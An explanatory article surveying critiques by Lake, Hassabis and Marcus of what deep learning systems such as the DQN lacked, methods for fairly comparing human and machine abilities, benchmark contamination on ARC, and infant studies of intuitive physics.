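# Which human cognitive abilities AI still lacks: intuitive physics, imagination, reasoning, planning and learning efficiency

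## What did Lake, Hassabis and Marcus say machines could not do?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that do what people do by thinking, such as recognising a face, following an argument or planning a journey. Researchers have compared AI with the human mind since the field began. In 1950 Alan Turing suspected that building a child-like machine and educating it would be easier than reproducing an adult mind, and several early AI researchers also published in psychology journals. The comparison drew renewed attention in the 2010s, when a family of methods called deep learning began to match people at recognising objects in photographs and to beat them at some games. Press reports often attributed this success to the methods' similarity to the brain.

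Three widely read papers then described what the new systems lacked. Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), cognitive scientists at New York University, MIT and Harvard, wrote *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, which reached its final journal form in 2017. Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017) wrote *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* from inside DeepMind, the company behind several of these systems. Marcus (2018), a psychologist who had been criticising neural networks since the 1990s, wrote the bluntest of the three, *Deep Learning*. Five abilities recur in these papers, though none of the papers gives all five equal weight: a grasp of everyday physics, imagination, reasoning, planning, and learning from little experience.

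### Image classifiers and Atari players

Deep learning trains neural networks, which are webs of simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, joined by connections whose strengths a computer can adjust. In an image classifier, the pixels of a picture enter at one end, pass through several "hidden" layers of units, and come out as a score for each possible label. The network is trained on pictures that people have labelled. The computer compares the network's output with the right label, uses an algorithm called backpropagation to work out how much each connection contributed to the error, and adjusts every connection slightly to reduce it. After enough repetitions, the network usually labels new pictures correctly if they resemble the old ones.

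The network that set off the boom in 2012 had 60 million adjustable parameters. Its builders trained it on roughly a million pictures from about a thousand categories. According to Lake and colleagues, it nearly halved the error rate of the best earlier system.

All three papers also return repeatedly to a second system, the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play video games for the Atari 2600, a console of the late 1970s and 1980s. DeepMind's researchers presented the method in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), and Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues gave the full account in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015). In reinforcement learning, a system learns from the rewards its actions earn (here, points in the game) rather than from labelled answers, and adjusts its actions to collect as much reward as it can over time.

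The Q in the name is a function. For a situation $s$ and an action $a$, say a particular screen and a push of the joystick to the left, it gives the total future reward that a player can expect after taking that action and playing as well as possible from then on:

$$Q^*(s,a)=\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\dots \mid s_t=s,\ a_t=a\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at time $t$, $\pi$ is a way of playing, and $\gamma$ is a discount that makes distant rewards count for less. A player who knew this function would only need to look at the screen, compare the values of the available actions and take the highest. The DQN is a neural network that learns to approximate this function. Before each move, it estimates the value of the action as $Q(s,a)$. After the move, it has a slightly better-informed estimate, $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$, which is the reward it has just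 received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new situation. Training shrinks the gap between the two estimates.

A naive version of this tends to go wrong because successive frames of a game are very similar and because the target changes whenever the network does. Mnih and colleagues therefore stored the network's experiences and trained it on random samples of them, a technique called experience replay. They also computed the targets with a copy of the network that they updated only at intervals.

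Mnih and colleagues ran the DQN on 49 games, with the screen and the score as its only information about how play was going, and compared it with a professional games tester. On a scale where random play counts as 0 and the tester as 100, the DQN scored above 75 on 29 games, which was the paper's threshold for "human-level" play. It fell short on the other 20. Mnih and colleagues wrote that games demanding longer-range planning remained a major challenge for every existing system, and gave as an example Montezuma's Revenge, the game on which the DQN scored lowest on this scale.

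The researchers trained a new network for each of the 49 games, using the same design and settings throughout. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on one game could not play another well.

### Model-free and model-based learning

The DQN is a model-free learner rather than a model-based one, and much of the criticism in the first two papers depends on this distinction. A model-free learner learns directly which actions lead to reward, without learning how those actions change the world. A model-based learner learns which situation follows from each action and where the rewards are, then uses that knowledge to imagine the results of different actions and choose between them.

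Two people can learn to get to work in a strange city in different ways. One memorizes the turns, left at the bakery and right at the bridge, while the other forms a mental map of the city. On an ordinary morning nobody could tell them apart, and the first may even walk faster. But if the bridge closes or the office moves, the first has to learn a new route by trial and error, while the second can quickly work one out from the map.

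Hassabis and colleagues described two weaknesses of model-free learning. It needs a great deal of experience to arrive at accurate values, and it is inflexible when the value of an outcome changes. The second weakness follows from the formula above. A Q-value combines how the game works with what the player wants in a way that can't be separated, so changing the goal makes every stored value wrong. Lake and colleagues illustrated this by inventing new goals for the Atari game Frostbite, such as getting the lowest possible score or beating a friend by only a little. They conjectured that a competent human player could switch to these goals with little or no extra learning, and found it hard to see how anyone could do that without a model of the game to which new goals can be attached.

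In model-based learning, planning with a complicated model is slow, often too slow for real-time control. People appear to use both model-based and model-free learning. The firing of dopamine neurons in the midbrain closely follows the error signal that a model-free learner would need, and there is considerable evidence that people and rats plan with a "cognitive map". With practice, planned behaviour can become habit. Engineers can also combine the two methods by training a model-free learner on imaginary experience generated by a model, an idea that dates from around 1990.

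AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a world champion at the board game Go in 2016, was already a mixture of this sort, with neural networks that recognised promising positions and a search that looked ahead through possible moves. Lake and colleagues admired it but thought it lacked the flexibility of a skilled human player, who can adapt to a larger board, a board wrapped into a ring, or a rule that the first player to capture a stone loses. Programmers would have had to rewrite and retrain AlphaGo for many such variants.

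### Lake: recognising patterns and building models

The 2016 paper by Lake and colleagues is organised around a distinction between two views of intelligence. In the first, which they call pattern recognition, learning means finding features that predict something of interest, such as a label or a high score. In the second, which they consider closer to human thought, learning means building a model of how the world produces what we observe, then using that model to explain, to imagine what might have happened instead, and to plan.

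One way to tell the two apart is to look at what else a learner can do with what it has learned. An adult who sees a single picture of an unfamiliar two-wheeled vehicle, with a platform between the wheels and a post carrying handlebars, can then pick out other vehicles of the same kind, as a classifier can. The adult can also sketch new examples, name the parts, say how they fit together, and combine them with parts of other vehicles into something new. The paper argues that people who learn the concept gain these extra abilities without further training. Lake and his colleagues tried to capture them in a program that learns handwritten characters from one example each, and offered the task to other researchers as the Characters Challenge.

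They said the image-captioning networks of the time also lacked a model. These networks often named the main objects in a news photograph correctly but missed the physical forces at work, the people's mental states, or what was causing what.

"Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" sorts its ingredients of human intelligence into three groups. The first is "developmental start-up software", abilities present so early in childhood that later learning can build on them. Intuitive physics is one of these abilities. Infants expect objects to persist, hold together, move along smooth paths and not pass through each other, and a person who brings those expectations to a new task has less to learn.

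The other is intuitive psychology, the understanding that agents have goals and beliefs and act efficiently on them. Lake and colleagues used an example to argue against replacing this understanding with a list of visual cues. Suppose one figure is moving towards a box and a second blocks its way. Infants and adults are likely to see the second as hindering the first, and a simple rule that whoever stops another from completing a path is bad could give the same answer. But if the box holds something harmful that the first figure doesn't know about, the second is helping. If the first knows about the harm and wants the box anyway, the second is being paternalistic. Each new case needs another exception to the rule, and the list becomes unwieldy. A learner that represents what each figure wants and believes can handle all of these cases in the same way. Lake and colleagues left open whether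 a large network trained on enough examples would be stuck with such a list, though they doubted that full concepts of agents and goals would emerge from training on prediction alone.

The second group concerns learning itself:

- Compositionality is the building of new ideas from familiar parts, as with the wheels, platform and post of the vehicle. A finite stock of parts then yields an endless supply of concepts.
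- Causal models represent, at least in outline, the process that really produced the data. A written letter, for instance, becomes a sequence of pen strokes instead of a pattern of dark pixels.
- Learning to learn means that earlier tasks make later ones quicker. Networks of the day could do some of this by sharing features between tasks, but in the authors' judgement none had come close to the speed and flexibility with which people pick up something new.

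The third group is about speed. Rich models are slow to compute with, yet people take in a new scene in a fraction of a second. The paper suggests using neural networks in a supporting role, training them to guess the answers that slow reasoning over a model would eventually reach. It also counts model-based planning as "an essential ingredient of human intelligence", since planning is how people use their models to decide what to do.

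Language has little place in this list. Lake and colleagues argued that children have the other abilities before they master language, and that language builds on them, but they granted that the full project would need language at its core. The omission is more noticeable now than in 2016 because the systems people compare with the list today are mostly language models.

### Hassabis: the brain as the only working example

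DeepMind's "Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence" is an unusual criticism because Hassabis and Kumaran also co-wrote the DQN paper. It mainly tries to persuade AI researchers to pay more attention to the brain. It argues that the space of possible designs for an intelligent machine is vast, that probably very few of them work, and that the human brain is the only existing proof that any design does. Neuroscience can therefore suggest new algorithms, and it can also give engineers a reason to keep working on an existing algorithm if the brain turns out to use something like it. The paper's main example is experience replay, which drew on theories of how the hippocampus, a brain region central to memory, replays recent events during rest so that slower-learning parts of the brain can absorb them.

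Hassabis and colleagues list the gaps in a section on the future. The first is an intuitive understanding of the physical world, meaning concepts of space, number and objects, for which they cite Lake's paper. The second is efficient learning, the ability to acquire a concept from a handful of examples. The third is transfer, using knowledge from one setting in another. For example, someone who can drive a car, use a laptop or chair a meeting will usually cope with an unfamiliar car, operating system or set of colleagues.

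The paper is most distinctive on its last item, imagination and planning. DeepMind's plain-language companion piece, by Hassabis, Summerfield and Botvinick (2017), in *AI and Neuroscience*, gives the example of planning a holiday. People use a model of the world to project themselves forward in time, so they can work out a route and what clothes to pack without making the trip first. The longer paper connects this with research on memory. When a rat pauses at a fork in a maze, activity in its hippocampus resembles the activity seen when it later runs down the available paths, as though it were trying out each one.

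The authors thought machines would need two further properties of human imagination. It is constructive, putting familiar elements together into scenes that never happened. It is also "jumpy", in that a person planning a journey moves between the destination, the main connections and the next few steps without simulating every step in between. By 2017 some networks could already generate consistent views of a maze well beyond the last real image they had received, but the authors still considered using such a network to plan a challenge for future work.

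The paper's earlier survey of current research identifies another weakness. A neural network that learns a second task tends to overwrite what it knew about the first, a failure called catastrophic forgetting. The paper describes a partial remedy, which slows changes to the connections that mattered most for the first task, but still calls the problem a significant challenge.

### Marcus: ten limits and one underlying problem

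Marcus's target is narrower than "machines". It is deep learning, which he describes as a statistical technique for classifying patterns, and he gives ten limits:

1. It is data hungry.
2. Its learning is shallow and transfers poorly to altered situations.
3. It has no natural way to deal with hierarchical structure, such as a clause inside a sentence.
4. It struggles with open-ended inference, where a text implies an answer without stating it.
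5. It is not transparent enough for people to see how it reaches an answer.
6. It does not combine well with prior knowledge.
7. It cannot inherently distinguish causation from correlation.
8. It presumes a largely stable world.
9. It works well as an approximation, but people often cannot fully trust its answers.
10. It is difficult to engineer with.

The fifth and tenth are engineering complaints that could apply to any unreliable component. Most of the others concern cognition. Marcus illustrated the first with a made-up word. A person told that a *schmister* is a sister over the age of 10 but under the age of 21 can immediately say whether they have one. Marcus wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning an abstraction from a verbal definition like that, and worked best with thousands, millions or even billions of examples.

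Marcus's example of the second limit was Breakout, an Atari game in which the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball. Mnih and colleagues had reported that the DQN discovered the best strategy, digging a tunnel through the side of the wall and sending the ball round the back. Marcus replied that the system "has learned no such thing", because it had no concept of a tunnel or a wall. He cited an experiment at the company Vicarious, in which a trained system failed after small changes to the game, such as moving the paddle to a different height or inserting a wall mid-screen. The experiment is good evidence that a high score can depend on very specific habits. But it doesn't quite test the claim Marcus was answering, because the Vicarious team used A3C, a later and more efficient DeepMind method, rather than the DQN.

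Marcus thought that many of the ten limits had one cause, which was that neural networks interpolate between examples they have seen but fail to extrapolate beyond them. He had shown this in 1997 with a simple task. He trained small networks to give back whatever number they received, using only even numbers written in binary. The networks then handled some even numbers they had not seen before, but they failed on every odd number, answering 14, for instance, when given 15. A person sees the rule "give back the same thing" and applies it to anything. The networks failed because every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the output unit for the last digit never had to switch on during training, and they learned to leave it off.

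Those networks had at most three layers, and Marcus conceded that later ones were more capable. But he claimed that the later ones still had the same trouble two decades on, based on other people's experiments with current systems. One was a 2017 study in which Lake and Marco Baroni found that networks failed badly when a task required them to recombine familiar pieces systematically.

Marcus raised common sense under the sixth limit, on prior knowledge. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had collected questions that people answer easily without special training, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, or whether pushing a pin into a carrot leaves a hole in the carrot or in the pin. As far as Marcus knew, nobody had tried to tackle such questions with deep learning.

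### Where the lists agree

Only one of the five abilities, learning efficiency, appears as a gap in its own right in all three papers.

| Ability | Lake and colleagues | Hassabis and colleagues | Marcus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intuitive physics | Core ingredient | Named gap | In passing, as an example of missing prior knowledge |
| Imagination | A use of models, with no heading of its own | Named gap, together with planning | Silent |
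| Reasoning | Through causal models and compositionality | No separate gap; touched on under physics and transfer | Central: inference, hierarchy, causation, common sense |
| Planning | "Essential ingredient" | Named gap, together with imagination | In passing, under hierarchical structure |
| Learning efficiency | Central: rapid model building, learning to learn | Named gap, with transfer beside it | First limit, with poor transfer as the second |

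The three papers are not independent. Hassabis and colleagues took their opening item partly from Lake's paper, Marcus cited Lake's paper on learning efficiency, and Marcus commented on a draft of it. Their agreement shows what informed critics thought at the time, but it adds less than it might seem to the evidence that any particular gap was real. That evidence has to come from the experiments.

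### Three different remedies

Lake, Hassabis and Marcus all wanted to keep neural networks. Marcus called deep learning a power screwdriver in a world that also needs hammers, wrenches and pliers. They disagreed about what to add.

Lake and colleagues wanted to combine neural networks with structured models of objects, forces, agents and causes. Ideally, the system would represent the world in something like a computer program, and neural networks would make it fast enough to use. They looked to psychology for guidance ahead of neuroscience, arguing that one should understand the mind's software before its hardware. They noted that backpropagation had long seemed biologically implausible, and that the field was lucky nobody had dropped it for that reason.

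Hassabis and his DeepMind colleagues put neuroscience first, as their title shows, but they define it broadly enough to include psychology, so their view is closer to Lake's than it looks. They differ more sharply from Lake on where a machine's model of the world should come from. They wanted systems to learn rich models from experience, without strong assumptions built in by an experimenter.

Marcus, by contrast, complained that the field was biased against prior knowledge. His example was a network that learned from raw pixels to predict whether a tower of blocks would fall, even though Newton's laws were already known. He proposed combining deep learning with symbol manipulation, the older style of AI in which explicit rules operate on variables. An equation such as $f=ma$ gives the right answer for values that nobody has tried, which his 1997 networks could not do. He repeated the proposal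 for a general audience in Nautilus' *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (2018). He thought neuroscience was not ready to help and might not be for decades. He also thought it was useful to train networks without human labels, for instance by having them predict the next frame of a film, but he did not see this as an advance towards open-ended inference.

A fourth option was to change little and use far more data and computing power. Lake and colleagues considered this as an objection to their own view. They sympathised with the hope and thought it deserved exploring, but were "not sure it is a realistic one", because training only adjusts the strengths of connections within a design that people have fixed in advance. Evolution, which did produce brains with these abilities, could also change the design.

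Lake's paper is more cautious than its reputation about whether the ingredients have to be built in. Lake and colleagues said that a "core ingredient" might be inborn, learned or some of each. They claimed only that human learning relies on these ingredients by the time a person meets a new character or a new game. Commentators still argued over whether the ingredients are innate, as Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2017) acknowledged in their reply, *Ingredients of intelligence*.

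All three papers describe the systems of their day. Lake and colleagues expected future networks to look very different and said they might acquire intuitive physics, an understanding of other minds and causal reasoning. Hassabis and colleagues reported early progress on every gap they named. All of Marcus's ten headings except the one about a stable world contain the words "thus far".

Marcus came closest to claiming a more lasting limit, in language. A system that understands language has to cope with an endless range of sentences and meanings, many of them new. Marcus wrote that deep learning, faced with such a problem, becomes "a square peg slammed into a round hole", and that the solution must lie elsewhere. But he was judging only deep learning, and he thought that machines which combined it with other techniques could go much further.

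## How can a machine's abilities be compared fairly with a person's?

DeepMind called its DQN "human-level" after comparing it with one professional games tester, who had practised each game for about two hours. A beginner would have scored lower, and an enthusiast with a month to practise would probably have scored higher. The team did nothing wrong in choosing the tester, but the label depended on that choice. Anyone who compares a machine with a person has to decide what task to set, how much instruction and practice each side gets, which people to test and what to measure.

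### Competence and performance

Psychologists who study infants and animals have long faced the same problem. They handle it with a distinction that the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced in 1965 between competence, which is what a system knows or can do under good conditions, and performance, which is what it does when tested. A native English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argued that researchers comparing people with machines had largely neglected this distinction.

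Allowing for test conditions can also confirm that a difference in ability is real. Chimpanzees that grow up among English speakers never learn to speak, but this may only be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but not the grammar. Because signing doesn't require a vocal tract, his failure is much better evidence that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

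Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, complain that researchers readily doubt that a language model's success shows competence, but seldom doubt that its failure shows a lack of competence. Language models are programs trained to predict text. To test one on grammar, for example, researchers can ask it which is the better sentence, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied". They can also check which sentence the model assigns the higher probability. The second method often gives better results, because answering questions about grammar is a separate skill from following it.

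The amount of computation a model is allowed also affects the comparison. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can refine its internal state many times before it answers. It was given a sentence about someone who needed larger jars because the *blank* were too big. Its top answer was "jars" after a few rounds and the correct "glow sticks" after more, so a tester who stopped it early would have recorded a failure of common sense.

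The distinction can also be used to excuse failures, though. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person on letter puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?". Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and the models did worse. Webb's team replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly unless they could run code. Millière and Rathkopf side with Webb and treat counting as separate from the ability being tested. But a critic could fairly answer that coping with an unfamiliar alphabet is a large part of what the puzzle was meant to test. More scores won't settle this unless the two sides agree beforehand on what the ability includes.

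Success without competence usually comes from a shortcut, a way of getting the right answers without using the ability being tested. Researchers can often test for one by removing the information that the ability needs. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 20 models that answer questions about pictures. Without the pictures, every model fell to between 49% and 60% on two-choice questions, where guessing gives 50%. The models' advantage over guessing had therefore come mostly from the pictures rather than the wording of the questions.

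### Giving both sides the same test

A dispute about nested grammar shows how much test conditions can matter. In a sentence such as "the keys that the man near the doors holds are old", the verb "are" has to agree with "keys", several words back. Yair Lakretz and colleagues reported in 2022 that people handled difficult sentences of this type better than language models did. Andrew Lampinen then pointed out that the people had received substantial instruction, training and feedback, while the models had been given no preparation. According to Millière and Rathkopf, when Lampinen added a few worked examples to the models' input, the models did as well as people or better, and handled deeper nesting than the people had been tested on.

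The examples may have taught the models something instead of revealing what they already knew. But the people's training may also have taught them something, so the original comparison could not support its conclusion either way.

Firestone suggests three ways of levelling conditions and illustrates each with a finding that looked like a deep difference between people and image classifiers.

Researchers can make the comparison fairer by giving the machine human limits. Changes to a photograph that are too small for people to notice can make a network mistake a cat for a dog. But the network reads every pixel, which a human eye does not do. When Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues designed changes to fool networks whose input passed through a simulated retina, the altered cat pictures gained doglike features. People who glimpsed the pictures also tended to see dogs.

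Researchers can make the comparison fairer by giving people the machine's limits. Some networks confidently labelled patterns of visual noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. The networks had no way of answering "none of these", so Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone made people choose from the same labels. People then picked the network's answer more often than chance would predict.

A fair test sometimes needs different material for people and machines. People can recognise an aeroplane from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy falls sharply when the patch shrinks below a certain size. Networks' accuracy seemed to fall gradually, which suggested that they recognised objects differently. But the experimenters had selected the patches based on people's performance. When Christina Funke and colleagues selected patches based on a network's performance, its accuracy also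 fell sharply.

One difference remained even when the comparison was fair. In 2018 Junkyung Kim and colleagues trained nine image networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same, and all performed at or near chance. On one version of the problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not reliably above chance after a million. Poor eyesight could not explain the result, people and networks chose between the same two answers, and even ducklings can manage a similar task. Firestone reasonably took this as a real gap, but the result applies only to those networks, and later designs need to be tested separately.

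Matching conditions by hand is slow, and researchers can make mistakes when they turn an old experiment into a prompt. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) partly automates this work. An AI agent converts a published experiment into a standard description, and a researcher checks it against the original. Together, these steps take about an hour. Software then uses the description to generate a web page for human participants and a prompt for models, so people and models get closely matched instructions, material and answer options. The collection began with 258 experiments from 100 papers.

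### Choosing the human baseline

Many tests of AI have no human score to compare with. Kang and colleagues checked 101 papers that introduced tests of visual question answering and found that 52 gave no human baseline. About 28 others gave one but not the number of participants. Only one paper mentioned a time limit for participants, and only one gave the screen resolution.

To test how much such details matter, Kang's team had people answer 960 picture questions under four conditions. In the hardest, people saw the picture for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, and got 67% right. In the easiest, they read the question first, looked for as long as they liked, and got 81% right. Thirteen of the 20 models beat people's score in the hardest condition but only six beat their score in the easiest, although the models, questions and scoring were the same in both comparisons.

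Even the second figure is not the highest score people can achieve. One of the tests, V\*, asks about small details in large images. Its makers had reported human accuracy of about 99%, but Kang's participants reached only 61% at best. They could not zoom in, and the details may have been too small to see on their screens. A model that beats people under those conditions may do so only because it receives a sharper image.

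The choice between individuals and groups can matter even more. In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey by Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026), lists human performance as 100% on all three versions of the test. But its text reports that on the second version, ARC-AGI-2, expert panels achieved this score, while the average individual scores 60%. On the first version, the average online worker solved 77% of the public evaluation puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 by early 2026, which is far above the average person's score but clearly below the panels', so it could be reported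 as either better or worse than humans.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces the third version of the benchmark, made of small interactive games, and describes all of them as "100% solvable by humans". Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two finished it, though six or more finished many of the games. The Foundation sets the baseline for each level near the middle of the range of performance among people who completed it, so those who got stuck do not lower it. This is a good way to show that untrained people can solve a game, but it does not show that most people would.

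In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, the philosopher Buckner (2021) uses the term "anthropofabulation" for judging other minds against an inflated picture of our own. He takes the idea from research on animals, where experimenters have tested children on a familiar carer's lap and chimpanzees with strangers behind a plastic screen, then attributed the difference in performance to species. In his view, critics of deep learning do something similar when, for example, they fault networks for being opaque, although people are often wrong about the reasons for their own decisions.

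The charge is fair against any claim that compares a model's average score with what the best people can do. But it does not address much of the case made by Lake and Marcus, because Buckner deliberately sets aside whether networks can build new ideas from parts, transfer what they learn to very different tasks, or tell causes from correlations. He calls these open empirical questions.

### Counting more than right answers

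A machine can do better than a person on one measure and worse on another. According to Vahdati and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 cost about $4,500 per puzzle on the first ARC set, and a year later GPT-5.2 cost about $12. They attribute most of the saving to running fewer attempts in parallel. They estimated that the cheapest leading models still cost 20 to 40 times as much as human effort, though that figure depends on how one prices a few minutes of a person's time. Other tests measure how many examples a learner needs or, in ARC-AGI-3, how many moves it makes in a game.

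Errors carry information that a total score hides. Two students who both get 80% may have missed the same questions or entirely different ones. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 64% of the questions and both wrong on 4%, so they would match on 68% by chance. Researchers therefore measure how far the actual overlap exceeds the chance level, using a statistic called kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{observed}}-c_{\text{chance}}}{1-c_{\text{chance}}}$$

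Here $c$ is the share of questions that both get right or both get wrong. A kappa of 1 means that they missed exactly the same questions, and 0 means that their results overlapped no more than expected by chance. Students who matched on 84% of questions would have a kappa of 0.5.

In Kang and colleagues' study, the closest match between a model and any group of people had a kappa of about 0.4. A single participant's kappa with the majority of the others was 0.63 when people could read the question first and take their time. The more accurate models, which process the picture and the question together, mostly made mistakes like those of people who had time to look. Simpler models that process the picture before they receive the question made mistakes more like those of people who had only glimpsed the picture, though their low accuracy alone would predict about as much. Kang's team warns that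 missing the same questions does not prove that two systems work in the same way. Models also leave fewer errors to compare as they improve, and the best one in the study, which scored 93.5%, left only about 60.

Many psychology experiments use questions that have no right answer, such as how much blame each of two people deserves for an accident. For these, Wu and colleagues compare the whole pattern of responses by computing the squared correlation, $R^2$, between the average human answer and the average model answer to each item. It is 1 when the two rise and fall together perfectly. Among 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026, the best reached 0.59 on experiments in text, 0.58 on images and 0.43 on video. When the researchers split the human participants into two halves, the halves matched each other far more closely, with a reliability of at least 0.92.

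The gap is large, and it concerns everyday reasoning about objects and people, which was central to Lake's list. But it measures likeness to people rather than ability, so a model that reasoned better than the participants would lose marks wherever they shared a mistake. Wu and colleagues also report that this likeness has grown much more slowly than scores in mathematics and coding. The trend is suggestive, but likeness is measured as a correlation and the scores are percentages of correct answers, so their rates of growth are hard to compare.

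### The unequal-experience objection

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* emphasized how slowly the DQN learned. The network played the equivalent of 924 hours of each game, compared with two hours for the human tester, and still did badly at Frostbite. A reviewer of an early draft objected that the person and the network might be "solving different tasks". A person comes to Frostbite after years of solving related problems, while the DQN starts with no experience and has to learn even to see. A twenty-year-old has been awake for more than 100,000 hours, over a hundred times as long as the DQN played.

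Lake and colleagues agreed and said this was their point. People never start from scratch, "and that is the secret to their success", so a machine that learns like a person must also bring rich knowledge to a new task. They doubted that training ordinary networks on many related tasks would be enough to provide this knowledge unless the networks also represented the world in terms of parts, causes and objects.

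Whether this answer works depends on the question. The DQN plainly could not pick up a new game as quickly as a person, whatever the reason for its slowness. But the comparison cannot show whether networks have a worse way of *learning* than brains do, because the two learners differed in what they already knew as well as in how they learned. Lake's team acknowledged that the learning curves might reflect different knowledge, different mechanisms or both. Separating these would take an experiment that changed one and held the other fixed, for instance by giving a network more relevant experience beforehand or by giving people a game in which their experience was useless.

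Buckner argues that critics undercount human experience. Human vision takes in roughly ten to twelve images a second, so an infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes gets at least 6,000 views of it, and the brain replays memories during sleep and daydreaming. Buckner thinks it would be fairer to count this as tens of thousands of examples than as one. He adds that people who learn a new written character from one example have spent years reading and writing others, and that the programs that imitate this feat contain knowledge their programmers put in by hand.

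That is a strong reply to claims about learning from a "single" example, but a weaker one when applied to the DQN. Measuring experience in hours of play counts views the same way for the person and the DQN, and the DQN also used replay, revisiting each frame about eight more times on average.

The objection applies differently to language models. They are trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so their failures can't be blamed on starting from nothing. When they do well, however, the test may have been in their training data.

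### Was the test in the training data?

Researchers call a test contaminated when its questions, or close copies of them, were in the model's training material. ARC's designers tried to prevent this by keeping the official test puzzles private and making each puzzle different. But when the ARC Prize Foundation checked Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, it found a sign that the model had seen ARC material in training. A model receives each puzzle as a grid of numbers that stand for colours. The Foundation's prompt did not mention ARC or say which number stood for which colour, yet the model's written reasoning used ARC's own code, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta.

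The model had evidently seen ARC material in training, but not necessarily the private puzzles. It could have learned the colour code from ARC's public puzzles, which had been available since 2019. We also can't tell from this detail how many points the familiarity added to the model's score.

The Foundation suspects that leading models have, intentionally or not, been trained on something like ARC-style practice puzzles, a subtler problem than leaked answers. A developer could have a model invent such puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and then train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, few private puzzles would be unlike anything the model had practised. Like a student who has worked through every past paper, the model would have learned something real, but the test would no longer measure how well it handles unfamiliar problems.

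Keeping test questions private doesn't solve this problem if they closely resemble the public ones. The Foundation therefore made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 different in kind from the published samples. It also excludes harnesses, the software that people build around a model to help it play, from the official ranking.

### Questions to ask of any claim

These questions apply equally to a claim that AI has an ability and to a claim that it lacks one.

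1. Which system did the researchers test, and when? A result about image networks from 2018 is not a result about "AI".
2. What would count as having the ability, and did they decide that before they saw the scores?
3. Did people and machines get the same instructions, examples, practice, time and view of the material?
4. Who were the people? *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how the developers recruited them, and any differences between the human and AI versions of the test. The same details are worth looking for in any field.
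5. Does the human figure describe an average person, an expert, or a group in which somebody found each answer?
6. Would the result change if the researchers counted errors, examples, moves or cost instead of right answers?
7. If the machine failed, did anyone remove the likely obstacles and try again?
8. If it succeeded, did anyone rule out shortcuts, for instance by withholding the key information or by using problems unlike any the model could have practised?

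## Does AI understand how physical objects behave?

Babies can't say what they expect a ball to do, so developmental psychologists show them two events that are as alike as possible, except that one is physically impossible, and time how long they look at each. If babies look longer at the impossible event on average, the psychologists infer that they expected something else. This method, called violation of expectation, produced much of the evidence that intuitive physics appears early in life, and AI researchers have since adapted it to test machines.

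### What infants expect of objects

In an experiment by Renée Baillargeon, a screen swings up and back like a drawbridge towards an object behind it, which should stop the screen. Babies as young as three and a half months looked longer when the screen seemed to pass through the space the object occupied, according to *Investigating the social environment of the A‐not‐B search task*. This suggests that they still had the object in mind after the screen hid it. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* notes that infants also look longer at many other events that adults find surprising, such as objects floating in mid-air.

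The machine tests use psychologists' names for these expectations. Three are on Lake's list: permanence (objects persist), continuity (they move along unbroken paths) and solidity (they don't pass through each other). The tests also cover immutability (objects keep their shape and colour) and support (they fall if nothing holds them up).

Researchers still dispute what longer looking means. Nine-month-olds who have found a toy in one place often keep searching there after watching someone hide it somewhere else, which is odd if they have understood hidden objects for months. A study that measured pupil size, another sign of surprise, also found a later age (*Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds spontaneously represent occluded objects*).

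Babies may also look longer at an impossible event just because it is new to them. Dunn and Bremner (2016), in *Investigating looking and social looking measures*, tested this with six-month-olds who had grown used to one object. The experimenters either showed them a different object or secretly swapped the first object for another. Looking time rose in both cases, so it could not show whether the babies were reacting to the secret swap or only to a new object. But the babies turned to look at other people more often after the secret swap, which suggests they had noticed something wrong.

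### The game engine in the head

In 2013 Peter Battaglia, Jessica Hamrick and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed that adults judge physical scenes by running rough mental simulations, much as a video game calculates how a pile of crates collapses. When you glance at a tower of blocks, you see only approximately where each block is. On their account, your mind tries several slightly different towers that fit what you saw and simulates what happens to each. If seven out of ten collapse, you feel fairly sure that the tower will fall.

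Researchers asked people whether various towers of blocks would fall, in which direction, and where the farthest block would land, then gave the same scenes to a computer model built on a game engine. Scientific American's *The Video Game Engine in Your Head* reports that people's judgments closely matched the model's. The model also predicts a mistake that people make: they tend to say a tower will fall when it is stable but would collapse if any block were slightly out of place. A calculation from the blocks' exact positions would correctly predict that these towers stay up.

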